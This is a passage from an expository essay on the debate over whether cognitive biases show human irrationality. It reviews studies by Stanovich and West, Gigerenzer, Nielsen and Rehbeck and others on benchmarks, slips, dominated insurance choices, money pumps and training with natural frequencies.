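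They then compared performance with scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. In an experiment with about 530 students, the combined score on seven reasoning tasks correlated at 0.55 with the SAT. In another, 121 of 150 students ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller" for Linda, and they averaged 82 points lower on the SAT than the 29 who did not. When students saw both versions of the disease problem, most chose consistently, and those who did scored higher on the SAT than those who switched.

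These results are a problem for critics who say that the benchmarks are wrong, because the critics would have to explain why abler students more often give what would then be the wrong answer. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had proposed the underlying idea in 1974, that people should accept a correct rule more readily as they understand it better. Their own study did not support the rule they tested, the part of expected utility theory that tells people to ignore any outcome that will be the same whatever they choose. Participants who read the arguments on both sides found the case against the rule at least as convincing and mostly kept breaking it.

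The method also gave an awkward result for Bayes' rule. Stanovich and West described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. They asked how likely it is that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has the disease. Students who put the chance above 90% had higher ability scores than those who put it below 10%. But in a group of 1,000 people, one sick person and about 50 healthy ones will test positive, so the chance is about 1 in 51, or 2%, and the abler students were wrong. *Reason and Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Faucher, 1999) reports that 45% of an audience at Harvard Medical School answered 95% to much the same question.

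Stanovich and West took such reversals as a sign that the benchmark might be inappropriate, and critics have long disputed its use in similar problems. In this case, however, the person is picked at random and we can find the correct answer by counting. Able people's answers are therefore only a clue to which benchmark is right.

The correlation with SAT scores is also ambiguous for the Linda problem. The SAT rewards people for taking a question literally and ignoring what a speaker would normally imply. Students who are good at this may read the Linda problem as the researchers intended, while others answer the question they would have heard in conversation. Stanovich and West distinguish working out what speakers mean from the analytic skill that such tests measure. Their correlation supports the standard answer, but the choice between two bets on Linda's job is a stronger argument for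 it.

Overconfidence on quizzes had almost no relation to ability, which fits the evidence that trick questions and random errors produce much of it. Even where ability is related to reasoning errors, clever people can still make many of them. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts the usual correlation between intelligence and tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning at 0.20 to 0.35, so differences in intelligence account for only 4% to 12% of the differences in performance.

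### Calling opponents irrational

Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, thinks that carelessly calling people irrational harms society. In *Stranger Apologies*, his blog about why people are more rational than they seem, he writes that we are losing "epistemic empathy", the ability to see sensible reasons for a view we think is wrong. He partly blames the heuristics-and-biases programme, which gave people an authoritative list of faults to find in their opponents. The phrase "heuristics and biases" has become five times as common since the mid-1990s, and American partisans also grew more hostile to each other over that period.

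When two trends rise over the same decades, that is weak evidence that one caused the other. Dorst concedes that causation is "nearly impossible" to determine here and that broader political changes started the decline.

His more recent work offers an idea researchers can test. "Rational Polarization" (2023) explores how people can respond reasonably to the same evidence and end up further apart. MIT News' *Why rationality can push people in different directions* illustrates this with two sound but imperfect studies of a new housing development, one predicting a large increase in traffic and the other a small one. Two neighbours, one expecting heavy traffic and the other little change, might each look closely at the study they disagree with and find a real flaw in it. Both would have learned something true, and both would be more confident in what they already expected.

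A fully rational neighbour would also remember that she had looked for flaws in only one study, and that a similar search might have found flaws in the other. If she ignores this, some of her new confidence is unjustified, and the MIT article allows that such selective scrutiny may not be entirely rational. But she did look at the evidence, so an opponent who accuses her of simply refusing to has misunderstood her. In 2025 Dorst was running experiments on how people process information and writing a book that covers polarisation, overconfidence and confirmation bias.

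Dorst also cites GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, which scored around the 90th percentile on the American bar exam but made the same error about Linda as most people. He concludes that such fallacies are side effects of a flexible general intelligence. The example shows that a very able reasoner can make this error, which Stanovich and West had already found in students. To show that the error is a side effect, he would need evidence that removing it makes a reasoner worse at something else.

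Nor does the loss of empathy, if it is real, make opponents any more likely to be right. What it changes is how sure people should be before they accuse someone. Suppose that wrongly calling a reasonable person irrational is three times as bad as overlooking a real error. If p is the probability of an error, the accusation is worth making only when

p > 3(1 − p)

which means when p is above 75%. In the invented example, a flag from the poor test falls well short of this, and a flag from the improved test passes.

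Presuming that people are rational can also be uncharitable. One reader of Dorst's blog asked whether it is more charitable to think that a politician's supporters have been fooled or that they understand his conduct and approve of it. Someone who refuses to fault her opponents' reasoning may end up faulting their values instead, with no better evidence.

### Excuses, and the case for presuming nothing

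In his 1981 reply to Cohen, Kahneman made fun of critics who recognise only two kinds of error, "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". He compared their explanations to a defence lawyer's standard pleas: temporary insanity, a difficult childhood, entrapment and judicial mistakes. He said one of these pleas would always restore "the presumption of rationality".

The philosopher John Broome pointed out that a defender can always excuse circular preferences by describing the options more finely. Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing A when she could have had B is not quite the same as choosing A when she could have had C, and if these count as different options, her preferences are no longer circular. But if she holds A and will pay a penny for each swap she prefers, she will trade A for C, C for B, and B for A. She then has what she started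 with and three pennies less, however finely anyone describes the options. Broome concluded that without some limits on which differences count, no preferences could be irrational.

A misunderstanding can itself be a mistake. A patient who reads "two tablets a day" as "two tablets with every meal" acts sensibly on her reading but still takes too many. Howard Margolis argued in 1987 that many participants in reasoning experiments similarly give good answers to a different question from the one asked, and that nothing in the instructions justified their reading.

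Stanovich and West noticed another sign of excuse-making. Panglossians question the benchmark when most people miss it, but never when most people meet it. Yet a bad benchmark can overstate people's rationality as easily as understate it. If psychologists had treated 95%, the test's success rate with healthy people, as the correct answer to the disease question, nearly half of the Harvard audience would have passed. Someone who cared about finding the right benchmark would look for mistakes of this kind too.

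Researchers could presume nothing, treat "reasonable" and "mistaken" as rival explanations, and test what each predicts that the other does not. One reason to do so is that calling a choice sensible is also a claim about the chooser. But behaviour alone does not reveal people's goals, so a researcher has to assume something about those goals before she can begin. Starting with a 50% chance that a behaviour is an error is also an assumption, and with the poor test in the example, it would lead her to believe that 69% of flagged behaviours are errors.

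The presumption of rationality is most defensible as a rule that a researcher who has found a bias should not call the choice a mistake until she has used specific tests to rule out the main explanations that would make it reasonable. Until then, she should say that she does not know, and should not call the choice reasonable either. Anyone who proposes a particular explanation, such as a hidden goal or an unusual reading of the question, should give evidence for it.

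The amount of evidence needed to call a choice irrational should vary by case. The man with the expensive car knows what he wants from it and what else he could have done with the money, and an economist would have to find out a great deal before calling his purchase a mistake. The student who says that the ball costs 10 cents has all the relevant facts on the page, and will usually agree that she was wrong as soon as someone adds up the two prices.

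## How to test whether a choice is a mistake

Psychologists' opinion of human judgment fell sharply between Peterson and Beach's review in 1967 and Tversky and Kahneman's article in 1974. People are unlikely to have become worse at probability in those seven years, but researchers had begun to give them very different tasks. Some critics think the newer experiments find too many errors. Researchers can check for this with a few tests, and at least one well-known mistake still counts as a mistake under them.

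### From poker chips to written problems

In *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021) classified 604 experiments, mainly by how much each let participants learn. The table compares the experiments that Peterson and Beach reviewed with the 30 in the four papers behind the 1974 article.

| Feature of the experiments | Reviewed in 1967 | Kahneman and Tversky, 1971–73 |
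|---|---|---|
| Gave feedback | 56% | 0% |
| Allowed practice | 40% | 7% |
| Used physical objects, such as chips or dice | 66% | 3% |
| Asked about people instead of objects | 3% | 78% |
| Offered money or another reward | 37% | 33% |
| Answers from each participant (median) | 77.5 | 3 |

In a typical poker-chip experiment, a participant saw twelve chips one at a time and revised her estimate after each. She then learned which of two bags the chips had come from and started again with another pair. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, she read about a sample that someone had already drawn and gave one answer. Kahneman later called this approach the "psychology of single questions". It was cheap and quick to run, and most later experiments on base rates, the Linda problem, anchoring and framing also used short written problems with little or no feedback. Rewards were about equally common in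 both research programmes, so money is unlikely to explain why their conclusions differed so much.

The original results are hard to compare because the two programmes measured performance differently. More recent experiments have presented the same kind of problem both as a written description and as a series of cases. In 2017, Armstrong and Spaniol asked 160 adults what a medical screening result implied. Some read statistics, while others watched a slideshow of individual patients. The readers' errors were about five times as large as the viewers'. In a similar study by Schulze and Hertwig, adults answered correctly 18% of the time after reading a description and 79% after seeing cases.

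Hertwig helped run the second study and has long worked with Gigerenzer, but the first study had similar results. The slideshow also makes the problem easier, because a viewer who remembers ten positive tests and two sick patients among them has almost finished the calculation. The experiments therefore show that people who cannot combine printed percentages may still learn the same facts well from examples.

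Learning from experience has its own errors. When people read the odds of a gamble, they tend to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are. When they learn the odds by sampling, they tend to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are, partly because small samples often miss them. Feedback can also correct one error and leave another. In one study, participants looked at photographs of people and guessed whether each person supported seat belt use. Those who learned from feedback that 80% were in favor guessed "for" about 80% of the time, compared with about 50% among those who got no feedback. But people who match their guesses to the frequencies in this way lose money when they guess where a light will flash. If the photographs gave no useful clues, always guessing "for" would have been right more often.

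### Is there a bias towards finding bias?

By August 2020, the database Scopus had recorded 15,159 citations of the 1974 article and 497 of Peterson and Beach's review. Lejarraga and Hertwig see the gap as a sign of how thoroughly the later programme displaced the earlier one. Collins (2018), in *The Rhetoric of Irrationality*, quotes the psychologist Lola Lopes, who studied how other writers used the 1974 article. She found that about 20% of the citations came from outside psychology, and that all of those used the article to support an unqualified claim that people are poor decision-makers.

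Citations measure influence, and an article can be influential because it is good. In their 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman proposed three heuristics that other researchers could test, while Peterson and Beach mostly summarised existing research. Critics who cite the 1974 article also add to its citation count. Tversky and Kahneman are not responsible for every conclusion that others drew from it, and in 1996 they complained that Gigerenzer had misrepresented their position.

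The claim that researchers have a "bias bias" also needs evidence. To show that researchers find too many biases, a critic would have to take a fair sample of published findings and work out how many are false or misinterpreted. Critics have mostly relied on famous cases, such as the hot hand, that they picked because something had gone wrong. Cases chosen this way can't show how common such errors are. Lejarraga and Hertwig's broader evidence shows that experimenters largely stopped studying people under conditions that help them do well, but it doesn't show what share of the reported biases are mistaken.

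Gigerenzer argues that experiments on heuristics and biases are a poor guide to life outside the laboratory. The philosopher Polonioli divides this argument into two claims, that the experimental problems do not resemble those in the real environment and that this mismatch changes how people perform. Polonioli finds too little evidence for the second claim and thinks the first contradicts Gigerenzer's own work on correcting errors. In that work, Gigerenzer's group taught people to convert probabilities into frequencies, which would be pointless if people never came across probabilities in real life.

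The slideshow experiments provide some of the missing evidence, at least for learning from individual cases, but Polonioli's other objection still stands. Lejarraga and Hertwig point out that people now meet written statistics everywhere, including in weather forecasts and medicine leaflets. A patient who misreads a leaflet has made a real mistake, even if she would have judged the risk well after seeing a hundred other patients.

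Researchers should test whether an error survives practice, feedback and meaningful stakes, and limit their conclusion to the conditions in which it appears. An error that disappears after twenty rounds is a beginner's error. It matters for a decision most people make only a few times, such as buying a house, but much less for one they make every week.

### Which questions, and what they asked

The psychologist Egon Brunswik complained in the 1940s that his colleagues chose the people they studied with great care but took very little care in choosing the problems they set. A well-known experiment on letters illustrates why the choice of problems matters. In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman asked whether letters such as R appear more often as the first or the third letter of a word. R is more common in third place, but people tend to say first because words that begin with R come to mind more easily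 than words like "park".

Lopes reports that 12 of the 20 eligible consonants are more common as the first letter of a word and 8 are more common as the third. Tversky and Kahneman used only consonants from the group of 8. Someone who answered "first" for every consonant would be right for 60% of the full set but for none of the ones Tversky and Kahneman used.

They had a good reason for this selection. B is more common in first place than in third, so a person who says "first" might be relying on memory or might simply know the answer. With R, memory and knowledge lead to different answers, so the experiment can show which one people use. Lopes concluded that such problems can reveal that people use a heuristic, but not that their judgments are generally poor. To measure how well people judge letters, a researcher would need to draw the letters at random. Before collecting answers, she should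 write down the benchmark, the assumptions behind it and the range of questions she wants to draw conclusions about.

She should also check what participants think the question means. The instructions said that someone had counted letters in "a typical text" and left out words shorter than three letters. When Lejarraga and a colleague classified this experiment, it was unclear whether participants were supposed to judge that text or English as a whole. This probably makes little difference, since a typical text resembles the language, but overlooking the rule about short words could matter more. A two-letter word such as "no" has a first letter but no third, so a participant who included such words would have a better reason to answer "first". She could detect this by asking participants to explain the question in their own words.

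Even the basic finding is in doubt. Gigerenzer reports that he and two colleagues repeated the letter study in 1998 and did not find the systematic bias that the availability heuristic predicts.

### Allowing for slips

People sometimes press the wrong button, lose concentration or hesitate between two options they like equally. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, had 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, choose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Most participants said they wanted to make the same choice whenever they faced the same two lotteries, but 46% of those who said this failed to do so.

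Suppose that a person has a stable preference but slips with probability e each time she answers. Two answers that ought to agree will then differ with probability

2e(1 − e)

which is 18% if she slips one time in ten. A researcher who finds that 18% of people break a rule linking two questions may therefore have found nothing except slips.

If people slip equally often on both questions, about as many should switch from A to B as from B to A. Many more switches in one direction suggest a systematic error, but they can also arise when one question is harder. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, and people slip 5% of the time on an easy question and 25% of the time on a hard one. About 20% will then choose A on the easy question and B on the hard one, and only 8% will do the reverse. This looks like a bias towards B on the hard question, although nobody's preference has changed. A researcher can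 check whether people slip more often on one question by asking each question twice. In this example, people would contradict themselves about 10% of the time on the easy question and 38% on the hard one.

### Predictions that could fail

Suppose a stranger has $10 to divide and offers a woman $2. If she refuses, neither of them gets anything. An economist who assumes that she wants only money will call a refusal a mistake. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people also care how their own payment compares with other people's. In a simplified version of their model, the value of a payment to someone who gets less than the other person is

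own payment − a × (other person's payment − own payment)

where a is how much she dislikes being behind. If the woman refuses $2 but would accept $3, then a must be between 1/3 and 3/4, because 2 − 6a is negative and 3 − 4a is positive. The model now fits her behaviour, but so does the idea that she refused $2 to punish the stranger for being greedy.

A new choice can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose she can take $4 for herself and $4 for another stranger, or $5 for herself and $9 for him. With a above 1/3, the second option is worth less than $3.67 to her, so the model predicts she will take the equal split. If she was punishing greed before, she has no reason to give up a dollar now, because nobody has made her a greedy offer.

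This test works only if the researcher keeps the value of a that she estimated from the first game. If she estimates it again after seeing the new choice, the model will fit whatever the woman does. Berg and Gigerenzer report that the economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked criticised Fehr and Schmidt for using very different values for different sets of data. Binmore and Shaked wanted researchers to fix one version of the model and see how well it predicted results that had not been used to build it.

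Explanations based on biases need the same discipline because, as Collins warned, a long list of biases can fit any outcome. After the 2008 financial crisis, Deutsche Bank's research department published an article suggesting 17 cognitive biases as causes. But bankers presumably had the same biases in the quiet years before the crisis, so the list does not explain why it happened when it did. Gigerenzer points instead to the bank's illegal conduct and irresponsible lending. In 2017 the bank agreed to pay $7.2 billion over these practices, which the US Department of Justice said had contributed directly to the crisis.

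Collins's main evidence, in Works in Progress, is a large study that compared 53 ways of getting people to go to the gym more often. One was to tell people that 73% of Americans exercised at least three times a week, up from 71%. Others used small rewards, sometimes as points that people would lose if they stayed away. The most effective programme rewarded people for returning after a missed workout. Predictions by health experts, behavioural practitioners and members of the public were all unrelated to the results. In a later study of ways to encourage vaccination, behavioural scientists again failed to predict the results, but members of the public succeeded.

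These failures do not prove that the biases are imaginary. If many of the 53 programmes were about equally good, nobody could have ranked them well. With so many programmes in the study, the top one may also have led partly by luck. But experts who understood why people skip the gym should have done better than chance at picking out the better programmes. A researcher who blames a missed workout on a particular bias should therefore say in advance which programme will help and which will not.

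### Would people change their choice?

The economist Itzhak Gilboa lets the person who made the choice decide whether it was a mistake. He defines behavior as irrational for someone if she feels embarrassed by it after being shown an analysis of it. The analysis should add only reasoning, because anyone may sensibly change her mind after learning a new fact.

This definition does not let a researcher impose a rule that the person rejects after understanding it. Its weakness is that it counts people as rational if they cannot follow an explanation or refuse to admit an error. The students who insisted that they had not needed to see the card with a circle on its left half would pass Gilboa's test. A confident researcher might also embarrass people into giving up a good choice.

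Nielsen and Rehbeck designed their experiment partly to avoid that last problem. They define a mistake as breaking a rule in a way that the person would not stand by after fully understanding both the rule and her choices. Their experiment had three stages.

1. Participants decided which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One rule was that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should also choose A over C. If a participant accepted a rule, it could make a choice for her that would determine her payment. Otherwise she would make that choice herself.
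2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had taken from earlier studies because people often broke the rules in them.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

The researchers tested six standard rules of choice. They also included the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A in the example above, to see whether people would accept anything an experimenter showed them. About 85% of participants accepted each standard rule, and only about 10% accepted each opposite. Yet participants who accepted a standard rule broke it about as often as those who did not accept it (30% versus 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

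The table shows what participants did about the conflicts. It also includes a later online experiment with 500 people, which focused on the independence rule. Under this rule, someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B should still prefer A when a coin flip decides whether she gets the lottery she chose or some fixed alternative.

| Rule that the choices broke | Changed the choices | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
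|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the remaining cases, participants did both or made changes that still broke the rule.

If a researcher had called all 468 conflicts with the standard rules mistakes, the participants would have agreed in just under half of the cases. In another 13%, they decided that the rule was wrong for them. They left the other 37% unresolved, and these are harder to interpret. Some participants may have been tired, since they left more conflicts unresolved towards the end, though in the main experiment this difference could have been due to chance. Others may not have understood the problem. The most popular rule was to choose a lottery that gives a better chance of winning more than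 any given amount. But participants left 49% of their conflicts with it unresolved, so people can approve of a rule in general and still fail to recognise when it applies.

The results differed greatly between rules. When participants broke the rule about A, B and C, they changed their choices in 66% of cases and gave up the rule in 5%. For independence, the figures were 34% and 16%. The online results give more reason for caution, because people changed their choices to fit the opposite of independence as often as to fit independence. Some were probably following whatever rule was on the screen. People who did better on questions about the instructions were more likely to accept independence and less likely to accept its opposite, which suggests that confusion was part of the problem.

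Nielsen and Rehbeck also did not let participants revise choices that already followed the rules, to avoid tiring them. Some people might have changed those choices too, so part of the 47% could be ordinary wavering. Their results are good evidence that many people regard circular choices as mistakes, but much weaker evidence that people regard violations of independence that way, which fits what Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 for a closely related rule.

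### Health plans that cost more whatever happens

Some choices fail nearly every test. In *Choose to Lose* (2017), Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor studied the health insurance plans that 23,894 employees of a large American company chose from a long menu. The plans differed only in their premium (the regular price of the insurance) and in how they divided medical bills between employee and insurer. One important difference was the deductible, the amount an employee must pay for care each year before the insurance starts to contribute.

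Suppose that a health plan with a $500 deductible costs $600 a year more than one with a $1,000 deductible, and that both pay for all care above the deductible.

| Cost of care in the year | Extra premium plus bills, $500 deductible | Bills, $1,000 deductible |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $600 | $0 |
| $500 | $1,100 | $500 |
| $1,000 or more | $1,100 | $1,000 |

The plan with the lower deductible costs more in every row. Economists say the other plan *dominates* it. At the company, nearly every plan with a lower deductible was dominated, yet most employees chose dominated plans. The extra cost came to 24% of the premiums they paid.

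Other employers also price plans this way. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, estimate that a high-deductible plan dominates a low-deductible one at roughly half of the firms they studied, with a typical expected saving of more than $500 a year. They suggest that this can happen without any intention to mislead, when an employer charges workers the difference in average cost between the two plans. If people who expect to need a lot of care prefer the low deductible, they raise that plan's average cost. The estimate covers the plans on offer and does not show how many workers at other firms choose the worse one.

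This benchmark is unusually reliable because it does not depend on how healthy the employees expected to be or how much they disliked risk. Random errors are harder to rule out, since most of the plans were dominated and even employees who chose at random would usually have picked a bad one. The fact that most employees chose dominated plans therefore does not prove that they were drawn to low deductibles. But a random choice that wastes hundreds of dollars is still a mistake, and most of these employees did not move to a better plan the following year.

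Many of the employees probably misunderstood the plans, but they were buying them with their own money, so this is a weaker excuse than it might be in a laboratory. They also had little chance to learn from experience, because they weren't shown what they would have paid under a different plan.

The best defence of their choice is that some employees had no savings. A worker who could not pay a sudden $1,000 bill might reasonably pay an extra $50 a month for a lower deductible, even though it would cost her more over the year. Low-income employees were more likely to choose dominated plans, which fits this explanation, but they could also have done so because they understood insurance less well.

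To separate the explanations, Bhargava and colleagues asked other people to make hypothetical choices between similar plans. The main cause of dominated choices was that people did not understand how the insurance worked, and fewer of them chose dominated plans when the researchers made the financial consequences clearer. Neither the length of the menu nor an informed wish to avoid high deductibles explained most of the dominated choices. These people were not the company's employees and had no money at stake, so the evidence about the employees' own reasons is indirect. It is still enough to overturn the presumption that the employees as a group chose rationally, although a particular worker with no savings may have had a good reason for her choice.

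## Whether biases are costly, correctable and grounds for nudging

Employees who chose dominated health plans lost money, and researchers could calculate how much. Few biases cause losses that are so easy to measure. Proponents of the irrationality argument still assume that biases in general are harmful and hard to correct, and conclude that governments should steer people's choices. Gigerenzer rejects both assumptions and the conclusion, but he has much better evidence that people can learn than that their biases are harmless.

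### Money pumps

The best-known argument that inconsistency is costly is the money pump. A person with circular preferences pays a trader a penny for each swap and ends up with what she had at the start. The trader can repeat this as long as her preferences stay the same.

A trader can also exploit a preference reversal. One pair of bets from a 1971 experiment looks like this:

- Bet A: a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1
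- Bet B: an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50

Bets A and B are each worth about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play A but put a higher price on B. Suppose a woman does this, pricing A at $3 and B at $5. A trader sells her B for $5, lets her swap it for A, and buys A back for $3. She now has no bet and is $2 poorer, and the trader can repeat the process.

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched the research literature for evidence that inconsistency harms people.

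| Kind of inconsistency | Articles examined | Evidence of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Circular preferences | 107 | Nobody whom a trader continually exploited |
| Preference reversals | 1,036 | Four studies tested for costs, which mostly shrank as people learned |
| Framing effects | More than 200, plus two bibliographies | A few negotiation studies with indirect evidence |
| Preferences that reverse when a third option appears | 200 | None |

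They also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for cases in which inconsistency had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The replies named ten studies, and only one seemed worth pursuing. In that study, people broke the conjunction rule when they divided hypothetical money between bets. Tversky and Kahneman had found something similar with real payoffs.

These totals make the result look stronger than it is. Only four of the 1,036 articles on preference reversals tested whether people who reversed their preferences lost money as a result. Gigerenzer later summarised the search as if more than 1,000 studies had shown that reversals and their costs largely disappear with trading or feedback. In his memoir, he also wrote that the search had found over 100 studies reporting circular preferences, but 107 was the number of articles that matched the search terms. The original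 article is more careful and warns that a lack of evidence for costs is not evidence that there are none.

In one of the four studies, people initially reversed their preferences 33% of the time. The rate halved after three rounds of trades that lost them money, and fell below 5% after nine. In another, all but two of 54 participants had stopped reversing after three rounds. Participants lost money until they learned, and by changing their behaviour they showed that they regarded the reversals as mistakes. People seldom get such quick and obvious feedback outside the laboratory, and the employees with dominated health plans did not get it.

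A money pump is also a demanding test of harm, because it requires a trader who knows the victim's preferences and a victim who keeps those preferences while losing money. A bias can be costly without meeting these conditions, since a single bad mortgage can cost more than a lifetime of losing pennies to such a trader.

Inconsistent choices can be sensible. Arkes and his co-authors borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket but takes one when there are two. His preference between an apple and nothing reverses when a second apple is added, which breaks a standard rule of consistent choice. But he follows the same rule of good manners both times.

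Consistent beliefs can also be disastrous. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, breaks no law of probability. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar belief, and by one estimate its failure to provide timely treatment led to about 330,000 deaths. In a survey of 125 academics, nearly all economists, the consistency of their beliefs about prostate cancer screening did not correlate with the accuracy of those beliefs. Accuracy mattered more for a decision about screening, and checking for consistency would not have shown whose beliefs were accurate.

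### Consistency and wealth

The strongest evidence that inconsistency goes with worse results comes from a study of 1,182 Dutch adults, *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014). In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts, x and y. The computer then picked one round and one of its accounts at random, and the participant received €0.25 for each point in that account.

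Suppose the first round offers a woman up to 100 points in x, up to 50 in y, or a mixture at that rate of exchange, and she takes 20 in x and 40 in y. The second round offers up to 50 in x or 100 in y, and she takes 40 in x and 20 in y. In each round, the combination she chose in the other round would have used only 80% of her budget. She therefore chose each combination over the other when she could have had either, and no stable ranking of the two can explain both choices. Her consistency score is 0.8 because both budgets would have to shrink to 80% of their size to remove the contradiction.

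She also passed up a better option in the first round. She took an even chance of 40 or 20 points when she could have had 40 points in x and 30 in y, for an even chance of 40 or 30.

The average score was 0.88. When the person who managed a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household typically had 15% to 19% more wealth than others with similar income, education, occupation and family structure. At the median household wealth of €93,000, an 18% difference is about €17,000. The main estimate comes from 517 households and is imprecise. Its statistical significance implies a 95% interval from roughly 3% to 33%.

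Choi and colleagues tested other explanations. The estimate changed little when they accounted for attitudes to risk, conscientiousness, how long people expected to live or past income. It fell somewhat when they added scores on a short test that includes the bat-and-ball puzzle. Dutch tax law favoured home ownership, and people with higher consistency scores were more likely to own their homes, so better financial decisions may be part of the explanation.

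One of their results is harder to explain this way. Someone who puts every point into x in every round gets a perfect consistency score, even though this often means buying the more expensive points. The researchers also calculated a stricter score that penalises these plainly inferior choices, but it did not help predict wealth once they accounted for the ordinary score. They suspect that the stricter score is a noisier measure of the same ability. But if bad choices make people poorer, a score that counts more of them might be expected to predict wealth better.

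Consistency and wealth may be correlated because consistent people make better financial decisions, because careful people are both consistent and thrifty, or because wealthy people get more practice at weighing financial options. The controls make some of these explanations less likely but cannot rule them out.

A change in English law provides some evidence on whether income and schooling make people more consistent. In 1972 England raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16. *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality* reports a survey of 2,700 people born shortly before or after the cut-off, who made 25 choices with real money at stake. The survey found that the change had raised education and income but had no effect on the quality of decisions. Extra income and schooling of this size do not seem to make people more consistent, so they are unlikely to explain the Dutch result.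 In Malawi, however, a randomised one-year programme that helped girls stay in secondary school did make their choices more consistent four years later. To show that inconsistency causes poverty, researchers would need to make people more consistent and then see whether they become wealthier.

Even in the laboratory, people who choose inconsistently do not always earn less. Arkes and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment with more than 800 participants, in which people whose choices were inconsistent over time and violated expected utility theory earned more on average than people whose choices were consistent over time and followed the theory. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk, household income and success at school.

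### Decision skills and life outcomes

In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff gave 360 people in Pittsburgh six kinds of decision problem. One kind tests whether people let past spending affect a decision. For example, someone who has paid $100 towards a $200 ring might find the same ring at another shop for $90. The first payment is gone either way, so buying from the second shop saves $10.

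Participants also said which of 41 bad outcomes they had experienced in the past ten years, from blisters after sunbathing to bankruptcy. Those who did better on the problems reported fewer of these outcomes. UBC Sauder's *Adult Decision Making Competence* gives the correlation as 0.29, so decision skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2020), in *Decision-Making Competence*, report that the link remained after they allowed for intelligence and social background.

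Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff later examined each outcome separately in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (2015). Participants in the better-scoring half were less likely to report 33 of the 41 outcomes. Eviction, home repossession and quitting a job within a week were among the outcomes most closely linked to decision skill after adjusting for age and social background. But better scorers were more likely to have run up over $5,000 in credit card debt, perhaps because banks lend them more, and to have got lost while driving.

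Poverty makes these results difficult to interpret. People from poorer backgrounds scored much lower on the decision problems, and a person with little money can fall behind on the rent without making any mistake. Age was more strongly related to bad outcomes than decision skill was. Participants also reported their own outcomes, and may have forgotten or concealed some.

The link is also weak evidence about any particular bias. One of the six tasks tests framing, but others test whether people can follow a stated rule for choosing a DVD player or judge which behaviour their peers would accept. So a person could be immune to framing and still have a low total score.

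Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman measured 17 biases per person in a nationally representative American panel, twice, nearly three years apart. They report in *We Are All Behavioral, More or Less* (2019) that people with more biases did worse on objective and subjective measures of how their lives were going, even among people with similar cognitive skills, financial resources, patience and attitudes to risk. In *We Are All Behavioural, More, or Less* (2023), they report that most people show several biases and that someone with one tends to have others.

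This study is newer than the search by Arkes and colleagues, and makes it hard to maintain that departures from the usual benchmarks are unrelated to people's welfare. But a policymaker cannot learn from a count of 17 biases which ones do damage. If a general lack of care or attention causes both the biases and the bad outcomes, removing the framing effect alone would change those outcomes very little.

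### Learning to interpret a medical test

The claim that people can hardly learn to overcome their biases is easier to test. Gigerenzer's main example concerns a disease that affects 10% of people. A test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. The task is to estimate how likely it is that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has the disease.

By Bayes' rule, the answer is

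(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%

Most people cannot work this out from the percentages. A common mistake is to pay too little attention to the base rate, which here is the 10% of people who have the disease. The calculation becomes much easier with natural frequencies, which are simple counts of people:

- Of 100 people, 10 have the disease, and nine of them test positive.
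- The other 90 are healthy, and nine of them also test positive.
- Of the 18 people who test positive, nine have the disease, which is one half.

The counts help because they already include the base rate. Each healthy person has only a small chance of a positive result, but there are enough healthy people to produce nine false positives. The disease in Stanovich and West's problem was much rarer, so healthy people with a positive result would outnumber sick ones by about 50 to one.

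Training in this method produced large improvements:

| Group | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| 160 gynaecologists, on mammograms | 21% | 87% |
| Final-year medical students | 23% | 88% |
| College students, two-hour course | 10% | 90% |

The gynaecologists chose from four possible answers, so before the training they did slightly worse than chance. The college students still got 90% right three months later. Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, who ran the student study, also taught other students to put the probabilities into Bayes' rule. Those students applied the rule to new problems just as well, but they learned less at first and forgot more.

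Kahneman and Tversky had explained base-rate neglect by representativeness. People expect a sick patient to test positive, and they forget how few patients are sick. This doesn't explain why counting people helps, but Kahneman and Tversky could say, as they did about the heart-attack survey, that counting makes it easier to see how one group lies inside another. Gigerenzer thinks that the human mind is adapted to learning from counts of cases, and that counts also require less arithmetic. Both explanations predict that natural frequencies will help, so the training results don't show which is right, and doctors can use the method without knowing.

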